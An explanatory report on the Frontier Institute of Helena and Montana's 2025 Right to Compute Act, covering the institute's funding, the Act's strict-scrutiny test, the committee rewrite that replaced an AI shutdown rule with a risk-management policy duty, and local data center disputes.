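# The Frontier Institute and Montana's Right to Compute Act

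## The Frontier Institute and the origin of the right to compute

The Frontier Institute is a free-market think tank in Helena, Montana. Kendall Cotton, a former adviser to the state's insurance commissioner, launched it in October 2020, and most of its work concerns housing, taxes, health care and energy. Outside Montana it is known for a single idea, the "right to compute," which is a claimed right to own and use computing tools for lawful purposes unless government can justify a restriction under a strict test. In April 2025 Montana became the first state to enact that right, through Senate Bill 212, the Right to Compute Act ("the Act"). The Act covers almost any tool that processes, stores or transmits data, including artificial intelligence. MultiState's *Montana is the First State to Guarantee Computational Freedom* (2025) counted 986 AI-related bills across the 50 states that session.

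### People, money and network

Cotton ran the institute alone for its first months, according to *How Montana ignited economic opportunity with Frontier Institute’s ‘Montana Recovery Agenda’* (2021) by the State Policy Network, a national coalition of free-market think tanks that work on state policy. The new institute enrolled in the network's accelerator program for start-ups, which supplied strategy, coaching and help with operations.

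The institute's ties to the network are loose. It is an associate member, according to InfluenceWatch's *Frontier Institute*, a profile in an online directory of advocacy groups. It has its own board and files its own tax return, and Cause IQ's *Frontier Institute*, a profile drawn from those returns, lists it as independent, with no parent body. The network has provided early training and later publicity. A second umbrella group, the Atlas Network, picked the institute in 2023 for Smart Bets, a program that provides extra investment and consulting.

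Computing seems not to have been part of the institute's initial pitch. Montana Talks' *Free Market Think Tank Launched in Montana* records that when Cotton introduced the institute on the radio, he talked about mail-in voting, coal markets, hospital capacity and COVID-19 contact tracing. Its mission then was to cultivate civic leaders "dedicated to breaking down government barriers so that all Montanans can thrive," wording it still used in its 2024 tax return. A newer version, on Charity Navigator's *Frontier Institute Inc*, is about keeping the spirit of the western frontier alive so that "today's pioneers are free to build, create, and innovate." The new wording suits a group that had since taken up a technology cause, though a mission statement is weak evidence of a group's priorities.

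The institute's revenue rose from $107,594 in 2020 to $337,791 in 2022. It reached $746,643 in 2023 and fell to $643,051 in 2024, according to Siviq, a site that republishes nonprofits' tax filings. Spending rose from $460,376 in 2023 to $587,690 in 2024. About three fifths of the 2024 spending went to pay and benefits, and Cotton earned $97,306. Other staff include Tanner Avery, the policy director, and an education coordinator. The budget is small for an organization whose bill legislators in other states have copied.

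The institute's funding sources are only partly public. According to InfluenceWatch, it accepts donations from individuals, foundations and corporations and does not name its donors. Foundations report the grants they make, however, so some donors can be identified from those reports. LucidoData's *Frontier Institute Inc* links the institute to two grants from the Lynde and Harry Bradley Foundation, a conservative grantmaker: $175,000 in 2023 and $85,000 in 2024. Together they equal almost a fifth of the contributions the institute received in those years. Cause IQ lists smaller grants from the Educational Promise Foundation ($56,000), the Atlas Network ($55,500) and the Mercatus Center ($26,500), a market-oriented research center at George Mason University.

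In describing its independence, the institute says it takes no state or federal funding and does no contract research. Consumer Watchdog, an advocacy group, quotes that statement in *Frontier Institute*, a critical file published in August 2026, and responds that the institute is "Koch-funded." The group says the institute received almost half a million dollars from Stand Together Fellowships, which it describes as a philanthropic arm of the energy billionaire Charles Koch, and credits the figure to InfluenceWatch. InfluenceWatch's profile of the institute, which relies on web pages from 2021, does not include that figure, so the claim needs a better source. If the figure is right, it equals a little under a quarter of all contributions to the institute from 2020 through 2024. The institute could refuse government money and contract work and still rely heavily on a few private donors, which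 its statement does not address.

The institute's most recent lawsuit also concerns donors. On November 3, 2026, Montana voters approved Initiative 194 by 65% to 34%. The initiative bars corporations from spending money to influence elections. The institute, a nonprofit corporation, sued that night alongside the Montana Republican State Central Committee and others. According to the Free Speech Center's *After win at the ballot box, The Montana Plan draws legal challenge* (2026), the plaintiffs argue that the ban violates the First Amendment and deprives them, their donors and their audiences of rights of speech and association. Winger (2026) reports in *Federal Lawsuit Filed to Overturn Montana Initiative That Prohibits Corporations from Spending* that the case is *Frontier Institute v. Knudsen*, before Judge William W. Mercer.

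Joseph Coco chaired the institute's board in 2024. Its other members included Rick Hill, a former Republican congressman; Lawrence Reed, a former president of two free-market organizations; and Daniel Zolnikov, the Republican state senator from Billings who sponsored the Act.

Zolnikov was a director by October 2021, when InfluenceWatch checked the institute's website, and the institute listed him again in its 2024 tax return. In spring 2025, just after the governor signed the Act, Pluribus News' *Montana emerges as tech policy leader* reported that he "serves on the board" and that the bill "emerged from" the institute. InfluenceWatch called him a former legislator in 2021, so he appears to have joined the board before he entered the Senate. The position was unpaid and took about an hour a week by the institute's estimate, so a financial motive is hard to see. Still, the bill's sponsor and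 the think tank were not independent of each other, so the praise each has given the other's work should carry less weight.

Most of the institute's policy victories are outside technology. Its first report, the Montana Recovery Agenda of December 2020, made eight proposals. According to the State Policy Network, Montana adopted seven of them the next year, including easier telehealth and direct primary care, in which patients pay a doctor a membership fee and bypass insurance. On taxes, the institute wants local budgets to grow no faster than population plus inflation. Its housing campaign brought together property-rights conservatives and climate and social-justice advocates, according to the State Policy Network's *How Frontier Institute Helped Lower Housing Costs for Montana Residents*. In 2023 the state enacted four of the campaign's proposals, including one that allows duplexes where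 local codes had permitted only single-family homes. These counts of adopted proposals come from the institute's backers.

### The technology agenda

The agenda began with privacy. One of the seven proposals that Montana adopted in 2021 expanded protection for residents' digital data.

Two years later Montana and Arkansas were among the first states to pass "right-to-mine" laws. These protect cryptocurrency mining, in which people run computers that verify transactions on a network such as Bitcoin's and earn new coins in return. Pluribus News treats the Montana law as the basis for the Act. The institute's role in the 2023 law is much harder to establish. Pluribus News credits the institute for the 2025 bill but not the 2023 one, and the State Policy Network and the Atlas Network wrote about zoning when they celebrated the institute's work in the 2023 legislative session. Zolnikov's place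 on the board makes some influence plausible, but it doesn't show that the institute wrote the law. The same legislature banned TikTok in 2023 over fears of Chinese access to Montanans' data, so its members had no general objection to restricting software.

The 2024 report on data centers, the large buildings full of servers that run cloud services and AI, is a firmer link. American Thinker's *Montana*, a friendly article in a conservative magazine, summarizes its case. The institute called Montana a "world-class" place for computing because the climate is cool and dry, natural disasters are rare and fiber-optic lines are already in the ground. It then argued that recognizing a right to compute would be a major step toward making the state a hub for the industry. The article does not explain how, but presumably companies are more willing to build expensive facilities where the law makes later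 restrictions difficult. The institute held this position before the 2025 session opened, and its argument was at least as much about economic development as about civil liberties.

During that session the institute also backed a bill on network tokens, the digital tokens that people use on a particular blockchain network. The bill would let companies built around such tokens organize as Montana entities, with some protections for consumers. Zolnikov, a director of the institute, sponsored this bill too and called it "the nation's first predictable framework" of its kind. The institute called it a "win for digital freedom" that combined legal clarity with appropriate oversight.

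Since then, the institute has addressed computing and energy together. In an opinion piece for the *Missoula Current*, Avery argued that data centers would create jobs, strengthen local tax bases and spread the cost of modernizing an aging electric grid over more customers. He added the condition that the state needs clear rules on who pays for what. However, Juhlin (2026), in *New data centers face opposition from registered voters in Montana*, reported a poll by Montana Free Press and Rutgers in which nearly three in four voters opposed new data centers in their own or neighboring counties.

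Consumer Watchdog directs most of its criticism at the institute's broader energy record. It cites a 2022 energy strategy that called for the "most affordable and reliable energy," the institute's objections when a judge halted construction of a gas plant in 2023, and briefs the institute filed in climate cases in 2024 and 2026. Consumer Watchdog interprets all this as disguised advocacy for coal and gas. The institute's stated grounds are cost and reliability, and its interest in data centers, which need a great deal of steady power, gives it a reason to care about both.

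### Where the idea came from

The bill came from the institute, but the idea behind it is older. Adam Thierer, a senior fellow at the R Street Institute, a market-oriented think tank in Washington, says in R Street's *‘Right-to-Compute’ Laws May Be Coming to Your State This Year* that he has argued for "freedom to innovate" and a broad right to compute for 34 years. His 2014 book *Permissionless Innovation* argued that people should be free by default to try new technologies without first proving them safe, and that anyone who wants to stop them should have to show that serious harm is likely. Thierer regards the Montana law as a targeted application of this principle to algorithms and computing, and says he had no part in writing the original bill.

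Zolnikov reaches a similar position by starting from property. In an interview with American Thinker, he compared personal data to land and said companies may innovate as they please, but "you don't get to innovate with my data without my consent." This helps explain a record that might otherwise look inconsistent. In 2025 he sponsored limits on what companies may do with brain data and consumer data, and in the same months, a law limiting what government may do about computers. In his view, both protect owners against trespassers. The Act keeps some of this reasoning by tying the use of computing tools to the existing rights of property and free expression.

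RightToCompute.ai, a campaign backed by Haltia.AI and the ASIMOV Protocol, also promotes the right to compute internationally. Talal Thabet co-founded both companies. Western MT News' *Montana Leads the Nation with Groundbreaking Right to Compute Act* quotes him welcoming the Montana law as a way for people to keep control of their data and use technology "on their own terms." Such companies have an obvious stake in light regulation, but the article attributes the push for the bill to Zolnikov and groups like the Frontier Institute, and presents the companies as supporters of a wider cause. New Hampshire legislators were working on a similar measure when Montana became the first state to enact one.

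Cotton has since become the idea's main traveling advocate. In March 2026, he appeared on a podcast from the legal publication Lawfare and discussed with Frazier why other states might follow Montana (Frazier and Cotton, 2026, *Should AI Laws Be Subject To A Higher Standard?*).

### The legal terms

The podcast's title fairly describes the Act's purpose. When someone challenges a law in an American court, the judge must first decide how closely to examine it, and that decision often determines the outcome.

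Courts apply rational basis review to most economic regulation, upholding a law if any legitimate reason could support it. A judge can supply that reason even if legislators never considered it and had no evidence for it. The challenger has to rule out every such reason and so usually loses.

Strict scrutiny puts the burden of proof on the government instead of the challenger. Courts apply it mainly to laws that limit a fundamental right, such as free speech, or that classify people by race. The government must show that the law serves a compelling interest, meaning a public aim important enough to justify limiting the right, and that the law is narrowly tailored, meaning that it restricts no more than the aim requires.

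Suppose a county bans racks of computers in private basements because the fans are noisy. Under rational basis review, the ban would survive without any measurements of the noise, because reducing noise is a legitimate aim and a ban might plausibly reduce it. Under strict scrutiny, the county would have to prove that the noise does serious harm and explain why a decibel limit would not have been enough. Even if it proved the harm, it would very likely fail to justify rejecting a decibel limit.

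The Act puts a version of the stricter test into ordinary state law. Under the Montana Legislature's *Right to compute* (2025), restrictions on owning or using computing tools for lawful purposes "must be limited to those demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored" to a compelling government interest. *The Right to Compute*, from the newsletter appleseedai, takes this to mean that lawmakers must produce evidence and can no longer rely on "judicial imagination or regulatory vibes." The word "demonstrably," which the usual formula lacks, supports that reading.

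A model bill is a template that an organization writes for legislators in many states to copy. The best-known producer of model bills is the American Legislative Exchange Council, which in August 2025 adopted a right-to-compute model that closely follows Montana's law, according to the James Madison Institute's *Safeguarding Computational Liberty in America*.

Preemption occurs when a higher government's law overrides a lower government's. States preempt city and county laws, and the housing laws that the institute championed in 2023 do this by overriding local zoning codes. Congress can preempt state laws because the Constitution makes valid federal law supreme. In 2025 Congress considered a proposal to bar states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years.

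## What the Act says and how it changed before passage

Zolnikov introduced Senate Bill 212 on January 24, 2025, and Governor Greg Gianforte signed it on April 16, according to LegiScan's bill-tracking page, *MT SB212* (2025). It took effect immediately. Before the bill passed, a Senate committee rewrote its only safety rule, and several published descriptions are still based on the earlier wording.

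### Passage

The Senate's energy and technology committee held a hearing on January 30 and approved an amended bill 13–0 on February 25. The full Senate passed it 50–0 in both floor votes. In the House, the Business and Labor Committee held its hearing on March 13 and approved the bill 20–0 on March 21. The House passed it 61–39 on March 27 and 61–38 in the final vote the next day.

The House floor votes split by party. Olness and Dietrich (2025) count all 58 Republicans in favor and only three of the 42 Democrats in *Senate Bill 212*, a page of the Montana Free Press legislative tracker. That is odd because all 18 Senate Democrats had voted for the bill, as had all eight Democrats on the House committee. The House did not amend it, so its Democrats rejected wording that their colleagues had just approved. At least five of the eight committee Democrats must have changed sides within a week.

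The reason for the switch is not clear from the roll calls. A party caucus decision or an objection first raised on the floor would fit the pattern, but both are guesses. Press accounts of the committee stage do not give a reason either, and Zolnikov is the only witness on the bill they quote.

Sagner's (2025) *Montana Lawmakers Move to Regulate Artificial Intelligence* quotes Zolnikov complaining in committee of "a lot of fear of the unknown" in a country that he said used to find innovation exciting. The Daily Montanan's *Lawmakers look to build artificial intelligence framework for Montana* reports that he also wanted to avoid favoring big technology companies over open-source developers. He told the newspaper, "Let's open the door and then start restricting in a narrow, detailed way."

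Desroches reports in *Montana lawmakers consider regulations for artificial intelligence* that Zolnikov described the bill to the House committee as a right with exceptions "that we are going to clearly articulate." Some of the exceptions were to come from other bills. Zolnikov co-sponsored three by Jill Cohenour, a Democratic representative, on people's rights in their name and likeness, sexually explicit fakes, and health insurers' use of AI. The House passed the first two, but a committee shelved the insurance bill after BlueCross BlueShield of Montana opposed it as vague.

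### The enrolled text

The enrolled text of the Montana Legislature's *Right to Compute Act* (2025), the version both chambers approved and the governor signed, is four pages long. It opens with a preamble about economic growth, national security and competition with "adversarial nations." One clause concerns technology leaders' fear that some uses of powerful computing "may pose a high risk to public health and safety." The clause dates from the introduced bill, which paired it with a shutdown rule.

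In the findings that follow, the legislature bases the right to compute on Article II, section 3 of the Montana constitution, which protects the right to acquire, possess and protect property, and Article II, section 7, which protects freedom of expression. Neither provision mentions technology, but the legislature finds that together they imply a "fundamental right to own and make use of technological tools." Judges have the final say on what a constitution means and may accept or reject this reading.

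Section 3 contains the operative test, a form of strict scrutiny. It covers government actions that limit people's lawful ownership or use of computational resources, and then adds the clause "which infringes on citizens' fundamental rights to property and free expression." The grammar is faulty and the meaning uncertain. A court could read the clause as a comment on restrictions in general, so that all of them face the test. Or it could read the clause as a condition, so that a company that could not get a permit for a server hall would have to prove an injury to its property and speech rights before the Act helped it. The findings support the first reading because they apply the test to "any restrictions," but courts usually give more weight to a statute's operative sections than to its findings, so the question remains open.

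The Act's definitions are very broad. "Computational resources" are any tools, technologies, systems or infrastructure, "digital, analog, existing, or some other form," that help anyone compute, store, transmit, create or use information. Read literally, this includes slide rules and filing cabinets. The examples given include sensors, networks, cryptography and quantum applications.

"Government actions" include laws, ordinances, rules, policies, permits, tests and administrative practices that restrict the "common or intended use" of these resources by an owner or the owner's invitees. The Act covers actions by the state, counties, cities and other political subdivisions. A public school district's ban on phones in class would seem to qualify, since a phone is a computational resource and the ban is a policy that restricts its common use. The district would then have to justify the ban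 under the strict test. A private employer or a federal agency would not have to meet that test to ban phones.

To justify a restriction, a government needs a "compelling government interest," which the Act defines as an interest "of the highest order in protecting the public" that no less restrictive measure could serve. Courts usually ask separately whether the aim is important enough and whether the government chose the least restrictive way to achieve it, but this definition combines the two questions. A city that overlooked a less restrictive option could therefore lose on both questions.

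The Act gives four examples of compelling interests and leaves room for others. One is making sure that a critical infrastructure facility under AI control develops a risk management policy. Another is dealing with conduct that deceives or defrauds the public. A third is protecting people, especially minors, from anyone who distributes deepfakes or other harmful synthetic content "with actual knowledge of the nature of that material." This example covers distributors, so a state that wanted to regulate the makers of the software that generates such content would need a different argument.

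The last example is preventing or stopping "common law nuisances created by physical datacenter infrastructure." A common-law nuisance is an activity that unreasonably interferes with other people's use of their land or with rights that the public shares. Constant noise from cooling fans could qualify. Higher electricity bills probably would not, so a county worried about them would have to argue that affordable power is an interest of the highest order.

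Two short clauses limit the Act's reach. One preserves all rights under patent, copyright, trademark and trade secret law, so a person who copies protected software cannot defend the copying as an exercise of the right to compute. The other bars reading the Act as preempting federal law. It probably changes nothing, because a state could not do that anyway.

### From a shutdown rule to a written policy

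The bill as introduced had a much stronger safety rule. The Montana Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 212* (2025) would have required anyone who let an AI system control critical infrastructure to be able to switch off that control and return the facility to people "within a reasonable amount of time." It would also have required them to have a plan for running the facility without the AI, and to review and test it every year.

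Zolnikov requested the change himself, according to the Montana Legislature's amendment sheet, which lists Jason Mohr as the drafter. The sheet gives no reason for the change and does not show whether a utility, a technology company or the Frontier Institute, on whose board Zolnikov sat, had asked him to make it. The committee adopted the new wording on February 25.

| | Introduced bill | Enrolled Act |
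|---|---|---|
| AI systems that trigger the safety duty | Any system that controls critical infrastructure | Only a "critical" system that does so |
| Return to human control | Operator must be able to switch off AI control | No requirement |
| Risk management policy | Implement it, review it every year and test it | Develop a "reasonable" one after deployment |
| Plans under federal rules | No provision | Count as compliance |
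| Interests that can justify a restriction | Public health or safety | Protecting the public |
| List of government actions | Includes fees | Omits fees |

The committee also changed the matching example in the list of compelling interests. The introduced bill listed an interest in people being able to shut off AI control of a facility and take over. The Act instead lists an interest in a risk management policy. If Montana later wants a shutdown rule, its lawyers can still argue that shutdown protects the public, which seems easy to argue, but they can't cite shutdown as a listed example.

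The changes in the last two rows of the table favor governments. In the introduced bill, a compelling interest had to be one "in public health or safety," which was hard to reconcile with the bill's own example of fraud. The final text drops those words, so a government can also rely on aims such as privacy or fair elections if it can show that they are important enough. Deleting "fee" may matter less, because cities impose fees by ordinance and ordinances remain on the list. A court might still infer that legislators meant to exclude fees.

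Both deletions appear to date from the same committee meeting. LegiScan records no later amendment, and the Daily Montanan's report on the first Senate floor vote quoted the test without the words about health and safety. The amendments relieved infrastructure operators of most of their duties but also gave regulators slightly more room to regulate, which makes it harder to see the rewrite as a simple win for one side.

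Some sources have continued to describe a shutdown requirement since the committee removed it. In March, Desroches told Yellowstone Public Radio listeners that the bill provided for returning a critical AI system to human control in an emergency. The compliance vendor Captain Compliance describes the finished law as requiring "a kill switch that lets humans take over, and annual safety reviews." Digital Policy Alert's *Right to Compute Act (SB 212)* (2025), an entry in a policy tracker, presents the shutdown version as still under deliberation.

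The official record makes the mistake easy. The bill's short title never changed, so LegiScan and the Montana Free Press tracker both still describe it as "requiring shutdowns of AI controlled critical infrastructure." Plain-text copies of the amended bill are more misleading. In the Montana Legislature's committee version, the new policy rule directly follows the deleted shutdown rule with nothing to mark the deletion, so a hurried reader would think both applied. MultiState described the change correctly within days of the signing, noting that legislators had softened the rule.

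### A power utility as an example

The part of the safety duty that remains is easiest to judge by applying it to an example, such as a Montana power utility that installs a machine-learning system to balance its grid. The system predicts demand, sets how much power generators and batteries supply, and can cut off some neighborhoods in an emergency to keep power on for the rest.

The utility's equipment almost certainly counts as a critical infrastructure facility. The Act takes that term from a state law against trespass and sabotage. That law's definitions section, the Montana Code Annotated's *82-1-601. Definitions* (2025), lists 22 categories of facility, including generating facilities, substations, electrical control centers and transmission lines, but not data centers or hospitals. Until 2025, a listed facility counted only if it was fenced or had a sign forbidding entry. The Montana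 Legislature's *HB 257* (2025), from the same session as the Act, removed that condition for the listed facilities, so a substation with neither now qualifies.

Another condition is that the utility lets the system control the facility "in whole or in part." Here it does, because the software sends commands directly to equipment. If the software only made suggestions and an engineer decided, the utility could argue that the engineer was in control.

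Whether the system is "critical" is much less clear. It must make a "consequential decision" or be a substantial factor in one, and the Act does not define that phrase. In ordinary English, cutting power to a neighborhood in January is consequential. But the wording closely resembles Colorado's 2024 law on algorithmic discrimination, in which a consequential decision is one that affects a person's access to things like jobs, loans, housing or health care. The Act's list of exempt software also suggests this narrower meaning. Exempting spell-checkers, spreadsheets and spam filters makes sense in a law about hiring or lending software, but very little sense in a law about what controls a dam. If a court adopted the Colorado meaning, the duty would not cover most grid software or most of the other industrial systems it seems to be meant for, which is a good reason for a court to prefer the ordinary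 meaning.

The utility could find more arguments in the exemptions. One covers systems intended for "a narrow procedural task," which might describe the second-by-second matching of supply to demand. Another covers systems that improve on work a person has already finished, such as an engineer's schedule for the day. Neither exemption fits the power to disconnect customers very well.

Another exemption covers technology that communicates in natural language to inform users, answer questions or generate content, if its terms of use prohibit unlawful content. Legislators presumably had chatbots in mind. A utility that ran its grid through an agent built on a language model might claim this exemption too, although opening a circuit breaker does not really give users information.

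If the system is critical, the utility must write a reasonable risk management policy that considers guidance from a recognized framework. The wording in the Montana Code Annotated's *2-10-205. Infrastructure controlled by critical artificial intelligence system* (2025) matches the enrolled bill. The utility may use the AI risk management framework from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency, "the ISO/IEC 4200 artificial intelligence standard," or any other nationally or internationally recognized framework. "ISO/IEC 4200" is apparently a slip for ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI within an organization. The error went uncorrected at every stage of the bill and is now in the code, but it probably does no harm because the utility may use any recognized framework.

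The Act requires little of the utility. The utility writes the policy after it deploys the system, with no deadline, so the software could run the grid for months before anyone wrote down its risks. The utility need not file the policy with anyone, publish it, test it or update it. The introduced bill required operators to "implement" their policy, but the Act only requires them to "develop" one. A plan "prepared under federal requirements" is also enough, and the Act does not require such a plan to mention AI. Large utilities already prepare plans under federal reliability rules, so some may have met the requirement before they bought any software.

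It is unclear who, if anyone, can enforce the Act. None of the seven sections of the Montana Code Annotated's *Right to Compute Act* (2025) sets a penalty or names an enforcer. However, the legislature placed the Act in Title 2, chapter 10 of the code and applied that chapter's provisions to it, so there may be a remedy elsewhere in the chapter.

The chapter's other part is the Private Property Assessment Act of 1995. It requires state agencies to check whether a planned action would take or damage private property in a way that the constitution requires compensation for. The Montana Department of Justice's *Attorney General's Guidelines* (2011) calls this an "internal management process." An agency must complete a written assessment before it acts, unless waiting would create an immediate threat to public health or safety, according to LegalFix's *2-10-105. Impact assessment*, a reprint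 of the section. Under the Montana Code Annotated's *2-10-112. Suit to invalidate state agency action* (2025), an owner can sue to invalidate an action if the agency skipped the assessment, and recovers attorney fees if the suit succeeds.

That remedy cannot be used against the utility, which is not a state agency. It would also do little for most computer owners. The Montana Code Annotated's *2-10-103. Definitions* (2025) limits "private property" to real property, meaning land, buildings and water rights, and limits the reviewable actions to rules and permit decisions about land, water or the environment. A data center's owner might be able to use the remedy to challenge a state environmental permit, but it would not cover a laptop or a complaint about a city.

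Outside the chapter, the state commission that regulates utilities could presumably ask to see the policy as part of its ordinary oversight, and a customer harmed in a blackout could cite a missing policy as evidence of negligence. The legislature could also add a penalty. If the utility challenged the penalty under section 3, the state could answer that the Act lists these policies as a compelling interest.

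By contrast, a company has sued to enforce the right to compute. In November 2026, CubCloud AI of Missoula sued the city, arguing that the city's ban on data centers violates the Act (Fairbanks, 2026, *Missoula AI company sues city over data center restrictions*). The city council had amended its zoning code the month before (Volheim, 2026, *Local Missoula AI company files lawsuit against the City of Missoula*). A resident who distrusted the utility's software could not bring the same kind of claim against the utility, because section 3 restrains only governments.

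## What supporters and critics say the Act does

Supporters say the Act's main benefit is that it makes governments justify their restrictions. In the R Street Institute's *Right to compute bills push back on AI regulation*, Adam Thierer says a right to compute "essentially reverses the burden of proof on digital innovators" and makes them "innocent until proven guilty."

The essay in appleseedai argues that the burden matters because courts in the other 49 states will probably uphold most AI laws under rational basis review, if necessary for reasons the legislature never gave. It adds that those legislatures have little reason to study a problem before passing a law, because a written record would give judges something to examine. It argues that lawmakers in Montana, however, must show that they considered milder measures.

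That argument works best for ordinary commercial rules, such as a license requirement for bookkeeping software. Laws that restrict speech already face stricter tests under the First Amendment in every state, so the Act changes less for those laws.

Taylor Barkley of the Abundance Institute, a pro-technology nonprofit, argues in a piece for the James Madison Institute that state laws already punish almost all harmful uses of AI, so officials can pursue people who use it for fraud or harassment without restricting general-purpose tools. He also expects universities and small firms to build more readily where the state can't ban a chip or model merely for being new or powerful.

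The Frontier Institute makes a similar case. Frazier and Cotton discussed the Act as a way to protect access to AI, while Avery has focused on the jobs and tax revenue that data centers could bring. Zolnikov argued that the state should allow the technology first and restrict it narrowly later.

Critics doubt that the Act protects individuals as its name suggests. They see it mainly as a limit on state agencies and local governments, because an ordinary statute does not bind later legislatures. They also expect data-center owners to gain the most. Gizmodo's *Right-to-Compute Laws Are Spreading Across the US, as Electricity Bills Skyrocket* reports warnings from unnamed critics that such laws could primarily benefit large corporations.

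### Whom the Act binds

As written, the Act binds all of Montana's government. The enrolled text from the Montana Legislature applies the test to "any law" and defines a government entity to include "any branch" of state government. That wording supports the essay's claim that legislators now have to justify their own AI laws.

The next legislature can repeal the Act by the same process used to pass it. It can also pass a conflicting law without repealing the Act, because courts generally follow the later and more specific of two statutes. The Act's findings also cannot change the Montana constitution, and judges have the final say on what the constitution means.

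Barkley would answer that the Act "affirms" a right that people already had. If the Montana Supreme Court agreed, the legislature could not override that right by passing another statute. But the protection would then come from the constitution, and the Act would be at most evidence of how legislators understood it.

A more modest defense is that the Act makes restrictions harder to pass and easier for courts to narrow. Opponents of a bill can ask its sponsor to explain how it meets the Act's test, and a judge who finds a later law ambiguous may choose the reading that fits the Act. Both effects could matter, but neither subjects the legislature's actions to strict scrutiny.

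The critics are right that the Act mainly constrains counties, cities and agencies, which, unlike the legislature, cannot repeal a state law. Supporters need not see this as a defect, because a person loses as much when a city bans their computer as when the state does.

The state's cryptocurrency law is more specific than the Act about what local governments may not do. Under the Montana Legislature's *Right to mine digital assets* (2025), a city or county may not keep a mining business out of an industrial zone or impose requirements on it that data centers do not also face. The Act has no such list, so a county attorney has to work out from a general test whether a particular rule is legal.

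The Act expressly covers cities, so a city would have a weak argument that it is exempt because the Montana Legislature put the Act in a chapter titled "State Agency Actions Affecting Private Property."

A local government has a better argument if a court reads the ambiguous clause "which infringes on citizens' fundamental rights" as requiring challengers to prove a constitutional violation first. But people who can prove such a violation have little need of the Act, and courts try to avoid interpretations that leave a statute without effect. Courts also try to give every word some effect, which counts against treating the clause as a passing comment.

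A middle reading avoids both problems. The challenger would have to show that a restriction burdens property or expression, but not that the burden is unconstitutional, and the government would then have to justify the restriction. Most owners could show a burden, since a rule that stops a company from running machines in its own building plainly burdens its property.

The words "lawful purposes" raise a similar difficulty. If a city could make a use unlawful by banning it, no ban would restrict a lawful purpose, and section 3 would not limit cities' bans at all. A court would more likely ask whether the computing would be lawful without the challenged rule.

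### Individuals and large companies

Barkley calls the right a "defensive mechanism" for individuals. His examples of government overreach include British identification rules, Chinese internet controls and President Biden's executive order on AI, which imposed requirements based on the amount of computing power used. The Act could not have stopped any of these, because it restrains only Montana's state and local governments. He also mentions American proposals to verify people's identity before they use an app store. If Montana's legislature passed such a law, the Act would be a poor defense against it, for the reasons above.

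The disputes in Montana are about data centers. The largest concerns Quantica Infrastructure's plan for a site of about 5,000 acres near Broadview, in Yellowstone County. The legislature also wanted to attract the industry. Its *HB 424* (2025) revised the special property-tax class for data centers and gave owners more time to build. This supports the critics' account of who gains from the Act, at least so far.

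Supporters can reply that the nuisance exception protects the neighbors, since a county could limit fan noise before anyone has to endure it. But the exception establishes only that the county's aim is important enough. The county must still choose a measure that restricts no more than necessary.

It also leaves out much of what residents complain about. *Counties take different approaches to data center regulation* (Drew, 2026) quotes Missoula County's list of concerns, which includes noise, vibration, heat, air quality, water and energy use. The first four could amount to nuisances. Heavy electricity use is harder to call a nuisance, and so is water use, unless the data center pollutes the water or deprives someone else of it. Yet Karen Hughes, the county's planning director, called energy and water consumption the crux of the problem. As an example, she said backup power for a 37-megawatt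 data center would be equivalent to all of Missoula's households.

CubCloud AI, the first company known to have sued under the Act, is not a technology giant. It was founded in Missoula, and its computing equipment takes up about 20% of its facility, according to MATR's *CubCloud AI Challenges Missoula Data Center Zoning Rules* (2026). The free-market Goldwater Institute in Arizona represents it through the Big Sky Legal Project, which westernmt.news' *New Legal Project Offers Free Constitutional Representation for Montanans* describes as a partnership between Goldwater and the Frontier Institute. The Frontier Institute, which originated the Act, is therefore helping to bring the first known case under it. The project offers free representation to people who cannot afford a lawyer or whose cases are too small to justify hiring one. This makes the right more useful to individuals than it would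 otherwise be, although the project presumably chooses which cases to take.

### Would a county ban survive?

Barkley says a right to compute "merely forbids broad, preemptive bans on tools" and leaves room for safety rules. The enrolled text goes further, because the Act can cover a rule that bans nothing. Whether the Act allows such a rule depends on who made it and how closely it is tailored to the harm it addresses.

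If a county permanently banned new data centers, the Act would appear to apply, because the ban is a government action and a data center is infrastructure for processing data. The county's best argument that the Act does not apply comes from the definition of government actions, which refers to restrictions on the use of computational resources "by its owner or invitees." A developer with an empty field does not yet own any servers there. The developer would answer that section 3 also protects the ability to own computational resources, and a ban on new facilities restricts that ability.

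If the Act applies, a ban on every data center, whatever its size or design, would be very hard to defend. The county could cite nuisance prevention as a compelling interest, and could argue that a secure supply of water and power is one too. It would then have to explain why noise limits, setbacks from homes, water-saving cooling systems and a duty to pay for new power lines would not be enough.

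Missoula County has adopted a milder version, a one-year moratorium that its commissioners unanimously approved in July 2026. It was the first by any Montana county, according to Montana Public Radio's *Missoula County approves one-year pause in data center development* (2026). Krambu had applied to put an AI data center at an old mill in Bonner, but the property owner withdrew his support shortly before the vote. The county used interim zoning, which requires it to identify an emergency and adopt rules that directly address that emergency.

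A temporary pause is easier to justify than a permanent ban because the county can say it needs time to find out which restrictions are necessary. A challenger could reply that the county's "emergency" consists of potential impacts, while the Act requires a restriction to be "demonstrably necessary."

The county's earlier conduct might also hurt its case. Kidston reports in *Krambu withdraws application for proposed Bonner data center* that the existing zoning already required data centers to offset their electricity use with new renewable energy and to recycle electronic waste. Projects like Krambu's also needed a special exception, and the planner Jennie Dixon said she had encouraged the applicants to "stay the course." A challenger could cite this as proof that the county was able to review projects one at a time. But no data center was proposed in the county when the moratorium passed,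 so no company was an obvious plaintiff.

CubCloud, an AI company, is suing the City of Missoula over its data center rules. The company complied with the old rules, which did not count a facility as a data center if computing took up less than half of the floor area. In October 2026 the council broadened the definition to close what city staff called a "loophole," according to Weiss (2026), in *Missoula AI company sues city over data center regulations*. MATR says the new definition depends on how a business uses its equipment. Fairbanks reports CubCloud's argument that the rules prevent it from expanding and that the city has neither a compelling interest nor a narrowly tailored ordinance. CubCloud's lawyer, Dave Roland, says the city simply considers data centers "the wrong type of business."

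The city attorney has promised to defend the ordinance. The city could argue that floor area is a poor measure of harm, since a small room packed with servers can use more power and make more noise than a large, half-empty one. A definition based on equipment might then be better tailored than the old one. But if the city applies the same restriction to every business that meets the definition, it still has to explain why limits on noise or power would not work for a company like CubCloud. No court appears to have ruled on this case or applied the Act in any other.

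Even without a court ruling, the Act has made officials cautious. In Yellowstone County, residents opposed to the Quantica project petitioned to require two-thirds voter approval for any data center. "We don't know what we have the power to do," the commission's chair, Mark Morse, said in *How MT's Right to Compute Act stymies data center regulation* (Vanderby, 2026). If a county drops a rule that a court would have upheld, the Act has limited the county more than its text requires.

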